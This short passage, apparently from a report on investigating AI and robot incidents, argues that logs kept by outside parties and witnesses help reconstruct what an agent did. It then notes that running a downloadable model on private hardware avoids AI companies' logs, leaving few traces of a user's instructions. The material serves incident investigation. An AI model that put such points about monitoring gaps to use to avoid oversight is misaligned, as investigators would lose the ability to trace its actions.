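Records that somebody else keeps are the best protection. The database in the example has its own log, and the company's network and the service that runs the model may have logs too. For a drone, radar, weather and jamming records serve the same purpose. Witnesses can also help. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot and had volunteer investigators consider both its log and interviews with the people involved.

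Outside records also have gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who runs a downloadable model on private hardware can avoid AI companies' logs. Companies that rent out computers might notice a large operation of this kind, but a small one on a home computer would leave traces mainly in the systems it entered. Those traces would show which account the agent used and what it took, but not what its user had told it to do.
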